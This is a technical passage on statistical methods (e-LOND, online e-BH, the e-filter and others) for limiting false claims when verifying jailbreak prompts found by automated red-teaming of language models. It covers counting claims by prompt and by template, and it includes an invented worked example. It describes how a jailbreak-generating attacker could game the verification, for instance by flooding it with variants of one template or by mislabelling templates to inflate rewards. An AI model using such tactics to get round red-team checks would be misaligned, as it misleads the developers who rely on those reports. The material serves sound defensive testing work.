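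Controlling the expected largest share of false claims over a campaign is a stronger guarantee than FDR control. If the first claim is false and the next nine are true, the final share is 10%, but the largest share was 100%. The stronger guarantee matters to a team that stops when the results look good. The false share when the team stops can't exceed the largest share, so the guarantee also controls the FDR under any stopping rule.

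Uncorrected LOND has a weaker guarantee here. Fischer and colleagues prove that if its null p-values are positively dependent, the expected largest share of false claims is at most α(1 + ln(1/α)), which is 20% for a nominal level of 5%. For one kind of negative dependence, the bound is 31%. They also show that the first bound is essentially the best possible for a related procedure, even with independent p-values, but LOND may do better.

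### What an e-value costs

For five successes in eight responses, with θ0 = 0.1 and θ1 = 0.5, the e-value is 536. This is weaker evidence than the exact p-value, because 1/536 is 4.3 times as large as that p-value. Corrected LOND divides its level by the harmonic number, which first exceeds this ratio at the 42nd candidate. From then on, e-LOND is more lenient than corrected LOND for this result, if both procedures have made the same number of claims.

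The crossover depends heavily on the result:

| Successes in eight | p-value | 1/E | Ratio | e-LOND is more lenient from candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00502 | 0.0168 | 3.3 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.00043 | 0.0019 | 4.3 | 42 |
| 6 | 0.000023 | 0.00021 | 8.9 | about 3,950 |
| 7 | 0.00000073 | 0.000023 | 32 | more than 10 trillion |

For a prompt that nearly always works, corrected LOND with exact p-values is better in any realistic campaign, partly because of the choice of θ1. An e-value built for θ1 = 0.9 reduces the ratio for seven successes to 2.6 but raises it for five to 29.

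The two procedures often agree, because eight responses can produce only a few different values. They disagree, for example, when a tester expects at most 100 candidates, sets each γ_t to 1/100 and α to 0.1, has made one claim before candidate 60, and then observes five successes for that candidate. The level is 0.002, so e-LOND requires an e-value of at least 500, and five successes give 536, which is enough for a claim. Corrected LOND requires a p-value of at most 0.000427, and five successes give 0.000432, which is slightly too high.

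Xu and Ramdas show that the harmonic correction is itself the price of turning a p-value into an e-value. Corrected LOND makes the same decisions as e-LOND would if it replaced each p-value with

1 / (αγ_t × k), where k is p × (harmonic number) / (αγ_t), rounded up to a whole number.

In the example, αγ_t is 0.001 and k is 3, so the p-value of 0.000432 becomes an e-value of 333, below the required 500. A conversion that doesn't depend on the levels, such as 0.5/√p, would give only 24. If a campaign has e-values for some candidates and only p-values for others, the red team can convert the p-values and run e-LOND on the whole stream.

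In two cases, one method is clearly better than the other. If the dependence is positive, LOND needs no correction, and because the exact p-value is never larger than 1/E, LOND is at least as lenient as e-LOND after the same number of claims. If the only p-value available is 1/E, e-LOND makes every claim that corrected LOND makes and sometimes more.

### Simulations against the p-value procedures

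Xu and Ramdas simulated 1,000 hypotheses with up to 200 observations each and set the FDR limit at 30%. The data for each test were correlated with the data for the L tests on either side. Over 500 runs, e-LOND found more real effects on average than corrected LOND at every value of L. LORD with conflict sets did better than e-LOND when L was small. Its power fell as the conflict sets grew, and e-LOND overtook it when L reached about 250 for large real effects and about 150 for smaller ones.

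A run of 50 variants from one template is well below those crossover points. A tester who knows where each template begins and ends would therefore probably find more real jailbreaks with conflict sets than with e-LOND. e-LOND does better when the boundaries are unknown or when the attacker keeps returning to old templates, since LORD must then withhold its rewards.

Two features of the simulation favor e-LOND. Each p-value was the reciprocal of the highest value reached in the e-value calculation, so corrected LOND lost power both from using e-values and from the correction. With exact p-values, corrected LOND could have outperformed e-LOND. The correlation also halved with each step between tests, so tests ten places apart were almost unrelated, yet the conflict sets excluded everything within L places.

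In a second simulation, the tests drew their data without replacement from one finite population, much as a tester might divide a fixed set of requests among templates. The limit was 5%, and the share of effects that were real ranged from 10% to 90%. Across that range, e-LOND again found more of the real effects than corrected LOND.

It did worst on a real dataset of candidate HIV drugs, where the researchers had to build the e-values from p-values. Nearly all of these e-values were either zero or slightly too small to pass. A randomized version solved this problem and found the most drugs. The randomized version reports a candidate whose e-value is below the threshold with probability α_t E_t, so a candidate at 90% of the required e-value has a 90% chance of being reported. The FDR guarantee still holds, but the decisions are harder to reproduce. Randomization added very little power in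 the first simulation, so a red team that computes e-values directly from its re-checks has little reason to use it.

### Spending a share of the remaining budget

e-LOND inherits LOND's main weakness, which is that γ_t keeps shrinking. With α = 0.1 and γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), the thousandth candidate needs an e-value of about 10 million if there have been no claims. *e-GAI* proposes levels that shrink more slowly. Its basic procedure, e-LORD, sets

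α_t = ω_t × B_t × (R(t − 1) + 1),

where B_t is the remaining budget,

B_t = α − the sum of α_j/(R(j − 1) + 1) over all earlier candidates j,

and ω_t is the fraction of it to spend on candidate t. The fraction rises a little after a test without a claim and falls a little after a claim. Claims never refill the budget, as they do in LORD++, but they still raise the level through the factor R(t − 1) + 1. A variant called e-SAFFRON starts with 90% of the budget and deducts nothing for a candidate whose e-value is at least 10.

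The gain in power was large in simulations of a time series in which each observation depended on the one before. The limit was 5% and 40% of the effects were real:

| Number of tests | e-LORD | e-SAFFRON | e-LOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 70.0% | 70.5% | 30.9% |
| 1,000 | 70.1% | 70.9% | 23.9% |

These figures depend on a good starting value for ω, which the paper sets to 1 divided by the number of tests. With 1 divided by the square root of that number, e-LORD used its budget too early and found only 22% of the effects in 500 tests. With 1 divided by the square of the number, it used too little of the budget and found 9%. To choose ω, a red team would need at least a rough idea of how many candidates to expect.

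e-LORD's guarantee is also weaker than e-LOND's. In e-LOND, each null candidate contributes at most αγ_t E_t, where γ_t is a constant. In e-LORD, the multiplier of E_t depends on earlier results, so it may be large when E_t tends to be large. The proof therefore requires each null e-value to have an expected value of at most 1 after every history, which is the e-value version of being valid given the past. Templates tested on one shared sample of requests fail this condition.

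A tester may be able to keep most of the power without that assumption. If ω never changes, e-LORD is the same as e-LOND with γ_t = ω(1 − ω)^(t − 1). The tester can fix this sequence in advance, so the guarantee under any dependence applies. For ω = 1/500, γ_500 is about 0.0007, compared with 0.000004 for the sequence 1/(t(t + 1)). At the paper's recommended settings, the adjustments to ω halve with each further result of the same kind, so ω soon changes very little. The more slowly decreasing sequence therefore probably accounts for more of the gain than the adjustments do.

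*e-GAI* also tests the methods on the number of taxi passengers in New York, recorded every half hour from July 2014 to January 2015. The data contain five marked anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a snowstorm. At a limit of 10%, e-LORD flagged 47 time points (4 outside the marked periods), e-SAFFRON flagged 46 (4 outside) and e-LOND flagged 33 (2 outside). In a separate run on p-values with a limit of 20%, 26% of the LORD++ flags and 36% of the SAFFRON flags were outside the marked periods. The marks are an imperfect guide to which flags are false, but the results fit the earlier evidence that SAFFRON is fragile under dependence.

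### Putting surplus evidence to use

e-LOND checks only whether an e-value reaches the bar. If a candidate needs 20 and has 536, the surplus has no effect on later tests, and neither does the evidence for a candidate that fell short. Xu and colleagues describe two procedures that use this evidence to lower later bars. Both control the expected largest false share under any dependence, and both make every claim that e-LOND makes when the sequence γ never increases.

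In donation e-LOND, earlier candidates transfer evidence to the current one. Write R for the number of claims so far. The level is

α_t = αγ_t (R + 1) / (1 − α(R + 1)W_t),

where W_t adds up what each earlier candidate i can give:

- γ_i × min(E_i, 1) if the tester did not report it
- γ_i × min(E_i − 1/(αγ_i(R + 1)), 1) if the tester did, so that it keeps enough evidence to justify its own place on the list.

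The cap of 1 makes the transfers safe. The e-LOND proof reserves a share γ_i of the error budget for candidate i in case it is null. If the donor is a real jailbreak, its share is unused, so transferring up to γ_i keeps the total within the budget. If the donor is null, the transfer only moves evidence that the budget already covers.

Closed e-LOND works differently. Before adding a candidate to the list, it considers every set of candidates that might be the null ones. For each set S it computes a combined e-value E_S, which is γ_1 times the e-value of the first member of S, plus γ_2 times that of the second, and so on. The tester may add the candidate only if, for every S, the false share of the new list would be at most α × E_S. The true set of null candidates is one of those considered, and its combined e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most α. Solving for the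 level gives

α_t = the smallest value of αγ_{|S|+1} (R + 1) / (1 + r_S − α(R + 1)E_S),

over all sets S of earlier candidates for which the denominator is positive. Here |S| is the size of the set and r_S is the number of its members already on the list.

A stream of two candidates shows the difference. Let α = 0.1, γ_1 = 1/2 and γ_2 = 1/6. The first candidate needs an e-value of 20. The table shows the e-value that the second candidate needs for each outcome of the first.

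| First candidate | Its e-value | e-LOND | Donation e-LOND | Closed e-LOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No successes in eight | 0.009 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Three in eight | 6.6 | 60 | 57 | 40 |
| Five in eight, reported | 536 | 30 | 27 | 10 |

Suppose the second candidate succeeds four times in eight, which gives an e-value of 59.5. If the first candidate had no successes, the second narrowly fails under all three procedures. If the first had three successes, the second still fails under e-LOND but passes under the other two, even though the tester never reported the first candidate.

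The 10 in the last row comes from the case where only the second candidate is null. Half the list would then be false, and the evidence against that case is E_2/2, so the condition is 0.5 ≤ 0.1 × E_2/2, or E_2 ≥ 10. The case where both are null adds no requirement, since the first e-value alone is large enough to rule it out.

Donation e-LOND can require too little evidence after a run of early successes. If the first ten candidates each succeed five times in eight, then W_11 = 10/11 and R + 1 = 11, so α(R + 1)W_11 equals 1. The tester would report the eleventh candidate even if it had never worked. One false claim in eleven is 9%, which is within the limit, but that report would not help an engineer. Closed e-LOND would still require an e-value of about 1.8, which is barely any evidence. The tester can prevent this by also requiring a minimum e-value, such as 20, for every report. The proofs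 cover every list that meets the procedure's conditions, so leaving out a weak candidate does not break the guarantee.

Closed e-LOND is slow to compute. At the t-th candidate, there are 2^(t − 1) sets to consider, though Xu and colleagues found a method that takes time proportional to t². Donation e-LOND takes time proportional to log t. In their timing test, a run of 3,000 hypotheses took on the order of an hour with closed e-LOND and milliseconds with donation e-LOND. An hour averages out to about a second per decision, which is short compared with a re-check. But closed e-LOND's total time grows with the cube of the number of candidates, so a list of 112,000, the size that Jailbreak-Zero could produce, would take about six years.

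To compare power, the researchers simulated 200 hypotheses with the false discovery rate limited to 10%. Each hypothesis had one normally distributed measurement, correlated with those of up to 100 neighbors on either side. Over 200 runs, both procedures found more real effects than e-LOND, and the closed version's lead over the donation version grew as real effects became more common. The e-values used the true effect size as their alternative, an advantage a red team won't have.

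On the taxi data, the order was reversed. Inside the marked periods, e-LOND made 8 discoveries, closed e-LOND made 10 and donation e-LOND made 16, so neither improved version is always better than the other. The researchers treat this only as an illustration because they estimated the e-values from the data with a method that doesn't guarantee an expected value of at most 1. The counts also can't be compared with those in *e-GAI*, where e-LOND made 33 discoveries under different settings.

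A team that can wait can use Fischer and colleagues' online e-BH, in which the tester may report a candidate long after testing it but never withdraws a report. At each step, the tester finds the largest k for which at least k candidates have e-values of at least 1/(kαγ_i), and reports those candidates. Suppose the first of two candidates has an e-value of 12 and the second 59.5. Both fail under e-LOND, which requires 20 and 60. Online e-BH with k = 2 requires only 10 and 30, so the tester reports both once the second result is in. The procedure makes every claim that e-LOND makes and also controls the expected largest false share under any dependence. It suits red-teaming well because a developer loses little by learning later that a candidate was real.

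### What the e-values still have to satisfy

e-LOND allows any dependence between e-values, but each e-value must still be valid for the candidate that the attacker chose. In the earlier example of null templates tried on the same eight requests, a template's e-value averages 1 over random samples of requests, but 5.7 when four of the eight are vulnerable. An attacker that submits more templates after each success can exploit this, so e-LOND, like the p-value procedures, needs new requests for each candidate or each committed batch.

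Shared data also complicates early stopping. If two templates face the same requests in the same order, the level for the second depends on how the first did on all eight requests, including those the second has not yet reached. A tester who stops the second re-check as soon as it meets that level uses information about responses still to come, and the e-value at that point may average more than 1. In their simulations, Xu and Ramdas avoid this either by using only the first i observations of each earlier test to decide whether to stop after i observations, or by stopping when the e-value reaches 1/(αγ_t), which doesn't depend on earlier results. Fixing the number of responses in advance also works.

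The choice of θ1 affects only power, but the effect can be large. A jailbreak with θ = 0.3 needs about 40 responses on average to reach an e-value of 500 if θ1 is also 0.3, and about 87 if θ1 is 0.5. *e-GAI* points out that past data can be used to choose the alternative. A red team could set θ1 from a prompt's search score or from earlier re-checks of similar prompts, as long as this information is independent of the fresh responses.

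Judge error is more serious because it makes the e-values invalid. The e-LOND proof implies that if null e-values have expected values of up to M instead of 1, the limit on the FDR becomes Mα. Suppose the tester assumes a perfect judge, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and misses nothing. With eight responses, M is 1.04⁸ ≈ 1.37, and a nominal limit of 5% becomes 6.8%. The corresponding bound for p-values was about 10%. If the judge flags null prompts at a rate of 0.18, M is about 11 and the limit is 57%, whereas the p-value bound was meaningless.

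This tolerance disappears as the tester draws more responses. At the same 1% error rate, 100 responses give an M of about 50. A template whose refusals the judge flags 40% of the time reaches an average e-value of about 880 after eight responses. The improved procedures then make later false claims more likely, because they treat that e-value as strong evidence and reduce the e-value required of the next candidate by more than e-LOND would. E-values therefore need the corrected null rate, with an upper limit on the judge's false-positive rate for that template, as much as p-values do.

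## Counting templates instead of prompts

The procedures described so far limit the false share of a list of prompts, but developers fix flaws, and one flaw can account for most of the list. Suppose a report contains 90 working variants of one template and ten unrelated false claims. Only 10% of the prompts are false claims, which meets a 10% limit, but ten of the eleven distinct flaws claimed, or 91%, are false. An engineer who investigates each claimed flaw once will waste ten of eleven investigations.

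### How duplicates dilute the rate

Katsevich and Sabatti (2017), in *Multilayer Knockoff Filter*, give a simulated example of the same effect. They arranged 500 variables in 50 groups of ten and gave a real effect to 70 variables, all in the same ten groups. A standard procedure with a 20% limit produced a list that was 21% false by variable and 58% false by group. The true discoveries were concentrated in ten groups, while the false ones were scattered across the rest. When nearly every false claim falls in a different group,

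false share of groups ≈ false share of items × (items reported / groups reported).

For the jailbreak report, this gives 10% × 100/11 ≈ 91%. *A generalized e-value feature detection method with FDR control at multiple resolutions* (Yu, Ming and colleagues, 2024) calls it a "common misconception" that controlling the FDR for individual items also controls it for groups.

Duplicates also make later tests more lenient. This is a form of the piggybacking that Ramdas and colleagues describe, and variants of a known jailbreak are probably the easiest way to cause it. Suppose a tester uses LOND with α = 0.1 and an equal γ for each of 1,000 candidates. The test level is 0.0002 after one report and 0.0091 after 90. If the attacker then submits 900 unrelated null prompts with uniform p-values, the tester will report about nine of them on average, compared with about 0.2 if the attacker had submitted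 the working template only once. An attacker rewarded for the number of reports therefore gains from both the variants and the false claims they let through.

One remedy is to give each claim a weight. Ramdas and colleagues define a weighted FDR in which a claim with weight u counts as u claims and, if it is false, as u false claims. If each of the 90 variants has a weight of 1/90 and each unrelated claim a weight of 1, the weighted false share is 10/11, the same as when claims are counted by flaw. Their weighted version of LORD++ controls the weighted FDR when p-values are independent. However, the tester must set each weight before seeing that candidate's result, and an extra claim must never lower a later weight. The second condition rules out the obvious rule of giving each new variant less weight as more variants of the same template are claimed.

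### Removing duplicates after the tests

Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, show that testing every prompt and then keeping one report per template can break the false discovery rate guarantee, because the filter may remove mostly true claims. In their toy example, filtering raises the false share from one sixth to one third. Control of the family-wise error rate does survive filtering, since shortening a list cannot add false claims to it.

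Focused BH accounts for the filter when it sets the p-value threshold. With m candidates and a threshold t, at most about mt null candidates will pass. To estimate the false share, Benjamini–Hochberg in effect divides this number by the number of reports before filtering, while Focused BH divides it by the number left after filtering. Suppose the report of 90 variants and ten false claims came from 1,000 candidates with a threshold of 0.01. Benjamini–Hochberg estimates the false share as 1,000 × 0.01/100 = 10%, and Focused BH as 1,000 × 0.01/11 ≈ 91%. Focused BH would have to lower the threshold to about 0.0001 to bring its estimate down to 10%, and nearly all the false claims would then disappear.

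The proof holds for positively dependent p-values if the filter is monotonic, meaning that smaller p-values or a longer initial list never reduce the number of claims it keeps. A filter that keeps the best variant of each template is monotonic.

A tester with e-values has more freedom. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for a fixed batch that returns a collection of acceptable lists. The tester can look at the results and choose any list in the collection without losing FDR control. That control therefore still holds after duplicates are removed if the shortened list is in the collection, but not every shortened list is.

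### One hypothesis per template

The tester can also count templates from the start, by testing a single null hypothesis for each template that no variant in its group has a success rate above θ0. The average of the variants' e-values can serve as the template's e-value. If the null hypothesis is true, each variant's e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so their average does too. This holds under any dependence between the e-values, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The variants can therefore share requests, seeds or testing days, provided each e-value is valid on its own.

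Vovk and Wang (2019) prove in *E-values* that, among methods that treat all e-values alike, averaging is essentially the best way to combine them under arbitrary dependence. Whenever another such method gives a result above 1, the average is at least as large.

The product of several e-values is valid if they are independent, or if each has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier ones. It can be much larger than their average. Two variants with five successes in eight responses have e-values of 536 each, which average 536 but multiply to about 287,000. But suppose two variants with θ = θ0 = 0.1 draw identical responses because the tester reused the seeds. The product is then the square of one e-value. Each shared response multiplies the product by 25 with probability 0.1 and by 25/81 with probability 0.9, or by 25/9 on average. After eight responses, the product's expected value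 is (25/9)⁸ ≈ 3,500, when it should be at most 1.

Even with independent re-checks, multiplying the variants' e-values is a poor choice if only some variants work. A variant with no successes in eight attempts has an e-value of 0.009, so two such variants reduce a product of 536 to 0.04.

Averaging also weakens the evidence when only one variant works. If one variant in 50 has an e-value of 536 and the others have e-values near 0, the average is about 11. The tester can use unequal weights that sum to 1, as long as they are set before the re-check. For example, giving half the weight to the variant with the best search score would raise the template's e-value to 268 if that variant is the one that works.

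With p-values, the usual choice is the Simes test, which multiplies the k-th smallest of n p-values by n/k and takes the smallest result. For the same 50 variants, it gives a combined p-value of about 0.02 (0.00043 × 50), which is stronger evidence than an e-value of 11. But the Simes test requires the p-values to be independent or positively dependent.

Rejecting the template's null hypothesis means concluding that at least one tested variant has a success rate above θ0, without identifying which one. A single pairing of template and request may be enough for rejection. To claim that a template works in general, the tester would have to test its average success rate instead. Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that the template is harmless.

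Counting by template also limits the number of false claims when the judge consistently mislabels responses to one template. In the earlier example, where about 34 of 50 null variants passed, the list would contain one false claim instead of about 34. The FDR guarantee still does not cover this case.

### Reporting templates and prompts together

Engineers need to know which templates to fix, and they need working prompts to reproduce each flaw. Running one procedure on prompts and another on templates can give contradictory results. *The p-filter* (Barber and Ramdas, 2015) gives an example with 20 p-values in four groups of five. One group passes the group-level test although none of its members passes individually, and another fails although one of its members passes. Keeping only the claims on which both analyses agree makes the list consistent but loses the guarantee on the false discovery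 rate, because removing claims can raise the share of false claims among those that remain.

Their method, the p-filter, sets both thresholds together. It reports a prompt only if the prompt's p-value is at most t₁ and its template's Simes p-value is at most t₂. For n prompts in G templates, the thresholds must satisfy

- n × t₁ / (prompts reported) ≤ the limit for prompts
- G × t₂ / (templates reported) ≤ the limit for templates.

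The p-filter uses the most lenient thresholds that meet both conditions, and it controls both rates under positive dependence. Yu and colleagues note that a later version allows arbitrary dependence and overlapping groups. Allowing overlap would be useful for jailbreaks that combine two templates.

An e-value version, the e-filter, reports a prompt only if its e-value is at least n/(α × prompts reported) and its template's e-value is at least G/(α × templates reported). Yu and colleagues give an algorithm that starts with both thresholds at 1/α, raises each just enough to meet its condition, and repeats until neither changes. With ordinary e-values, the e-LOND argument applies separately to prompts and templates, so both guarantees hold under any dependence.

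Controlling both rates can also shorten the list of individual findings. In Katsevich and Sabatti's example, a method that controls both, with each limit set at 20%, reduced the false share to 5% for variables and 17% for groups.

| Method | What it reports | Dependence allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Focused BH | One prompt per template | Positive |
| p-filter | Prompts and their templates | Positive |
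| e-filter | Prompts and their templates | Any |
| e-LOND on averaged e-values | Templates | Any |

*Catch me if you can* (2023) is instead designed to report the most specific claim that the evidence supports. For jailbreaks, the list might name an exact prompt where the evidence is strong and only a template where it is weaker. The method controls one FDR for the whole mixed list, so a developer would not know what share of the templates alone might be false.

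### Deciding which prompts share a template

The groups must not depend on the re-check results. Suppose a tester re-checks many null prompts eight times each, with θ = θ0 = 0.1, and then declares every prompt with five or more successes to be its own template. The e-values of these templates average about 840, while a valid null e-value averages at most 1. Katsevich and Sabatti likewise require testers to define groups without looking at the data.

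The attacker's own records are the easiest source of labels. A program that mutates prompts can store the ancestor of each one, so the tester knows the groups before drawing fresh responses. But after many mutations, a descendant may exploit a different weakness from its ancestor. The labels also become unreliable if they affect the attacker's reward, because an attacker rewarded for each distinct template could label 90 variants as 90 templates and bring back the original dilution. A separate program should therefore assign the labels.

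Text similarity can be measured without the attacker's cooperation, but it is an equally poor guide to shared flaws and to dependence. Comparing the components of each attack, as the AI Security Leaderboard does, is probably better when the attacker builds its prompts from known parts.

Grouping prompts by the fix that stops them comes closest to what a developer means by one flaw. But developers usually learn which prompts share a fix only after repairing something, and they repair what the tester has reported, so the groups would depend on the results. To avoid this, the tester can group the candidates before the re-check by sending each one to versions of the target with different fixes and seeing which fix stops it. The tester then draws new responses from the original target for the re-check.

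If the groups are fixed in advance, grouping mistakes do not invalidate the tests, but they change what the count means. Splitting one flaw into several templates restores some of the dilution. Merging two flaws into one template can hide the second, because the developer may fix the first and stop looking.

Sometimes a developer learns too late that two reported templates have the same cause. The e-LOND argument gives a rule that still works in this case. Let D be the number of distinct templates on the list, and require every reported prompt i to have an e-value of at least 1/(αγ_i D). Each false template then includes a null prompt for which αγ_i E_i is at least 1/D. The share of false templates is therefore at most α times the sum of γ_i E_i over the null prompts, and this bound has expected value at most α. The argument holds for any grouping, even one based on the results. After merging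 two templates, the tester recalculates D and removes prompts that no longer qualify. The disadvantages are that the tester may have to withdraw some reports and that the rule cannot combine weak evidence from several variants.

### Variants that arrive after the verdict

An attacker may return to a template after the tester has decided about it, but the tester can't simply update the average and report the template whenever the average is high enough. Suppose the first variant's e-value is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the second's is 2 minus the first. Each has an expected value of 1. A tester who can choose between the first e-value and the average of both will get 2 half the time and 1 otherwise, an expected value of 1.5.

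Weights fixed in advance avoid this problem. The template's e-value is

w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + w₃E₃ + …,

where the weights sum to at most 1. If the tester expects 50 variants, each can have a weight of 1/50, and if the number is unknown, w_j can be 1/(j(j + 1)). This sum never falls as variants arrive, and its final value has an expected value of at most 1, so choosing a convenient moment to report gives no unfair advantage.

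Because a template's evidence can grow, the tester needs a procedure that can report a template it initially left out. Online e-BH, which lowers the required e-value as the list of reports grows, can do this for templates as well as prompts. A template can join the list late because a new variant succeeds or because other discoveries lower the e-value it needs. Its e-value never falls, so the tester still never has to withdraw a report. The proof for prompts also applies to templates, with each template's final e-value in place of a prompt's.

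A new variant of a template already on the list does not count as a new claim. But if the developer has patched the target, the tester should start a new hypothesis, because the old one was about a different system.

In simulations by Fischer and colleagues, online e-BH found substantially more real effects than e-LOND when the effects were weak, and the gain was slightly smaller when they were strong. They also describe "boosting", which uses the known distribution of an e-value under the null hypothesis to increase the e-value. With α = 0.1 and an equal γ for each of 20 prompts, online e-BH compares e-values only with 200, 100, 66.7 and so on down to 10, so rounding each one down to the nearest of these values changes no decisions. For eight responses and θ = θ0 = 0.1, the rounded e-value averages about 0.32. The tester can multiply every e-value by 1.68 before rounding and keep that average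 below 1. Four successes then give an e-value of 100 instead of 59.5.

The corresponding procedure for p-values is online BH. It makes every claim that LOND makes and controls the FDR under positive dependence, and its power in simulations was similar to LORD's. It is therefore a good option for variants that tend to pass together, as long as the tester can wait. Under arbitrary dependence, however, its FDR can approach 100% in a long enough stream.

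Some decisions must be final by a certain date, for example when a developer must decide what to fix before releasing a model. Fisher (2021), in *Online Control of the False Discovery Rate under "Decision Deadlines"*, gives each hypothesis its own deadline. The tester decides immediately whether to report it and, if not, may still report it until the deadline passes. Fischer and colleagues adapt the method to e-values, and their version controls the expected largest false share under any dependence. It is the same as e-LOND when every deadline is immediate and the same as online e-BH when there are no deadlines. Xu and colleagues improve both online e-BH and the deadline version by transferring surplus evidence between candidates, as in donation e-LOND.

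### Three templates, counted both ways

The counts in the following example stream are invented. The tester plans for up to 20 prompts, in five templates of four variants each, but the attacker submits only three templates, A, B and C. Each re-check uses eight fresh responses and a judge that makes no errors, with θ0 = 0.1, θ1 = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The tester uses online e-BH without boosting and divides the budget equally.

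An e-value must be at least 200/k when counting prompts, where k is the number of prompts reported. When counting templates, the average e-value over a template's four planned variants must be at least 50/k, where k is now the number of templates reported. Variants that have not arrived count as zero in the average.

| Prompt | Successes | E-value | Template's e-value so far | New reports by prompt | New reports by template |
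|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 4 | 59.5 | 14.9 | – | – |
| A1 | 6 | 4,823 | 1,206 | A1 | A |
| A2 | 5 | 536 | 1,340 | A2 | – |
| B1 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.002 | – | – |
| B2 | 4 | 59.5 | 14.9 | B2, C1 | – |
| A3 | 7 | 43,403 | 12,190 | A3 | – |
| C2 | 1 | 0.08 | 14.9 | – | – |
| C3 | 4 | 59.5 | 29.8 | C3 | C |
| A4 | 5 | 536 | 12,324 | A4 | – |
| B3 | 1 | 0.08 | 14.9 | – | – |
| B4 | 0 | 0.009 | 14.9 | – | – |
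| C4 | 2 | 0.73 | 30.0 | – | – |

When B2 arrives, the tester has already reported A1 and A2. With B2 and C1, four prompts have e-values above 200/4 = 50, so the tester reports B2 and C1 too. If A1 and A2 had counted as one discovery, each of the three discoveries would have needed an e-value of 200/3 ≈ 66.7, and neither B2 nor C1 would have passed.

Under template counting, B never qualifies because its e-value of 14.9 is below the 16.7 needed for a third template. C has the same e-value at first and also fails, but C3 raises it to 29.8, above the 25 needed for a second template. If a model release had forced a final decision on C before C3 arrived, C would have stayed off the list.

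Suppose A1 to A4, C1 and C3 are real jailbreaks and B2 succeeded by luck. The list of prompts then has seven entries, and one of them (14%) is false. But those entries come from three templates, and one of the three (33%) is false. The list of templates contains only A and C, which are both real.

The guarantee for the list of templates does not cover individual prompts given as examples. To guarantee the examples too, the tester can run the e-filter at the end with a 10% limit for prompts and a 10% limit for templates. With six prompts and two templates on the list, each prompt needs an e-value of at least 33.3 and each template needs at least 25. The tester reports A1 to A4, C1 and C3, and drops B2 because its template fails.
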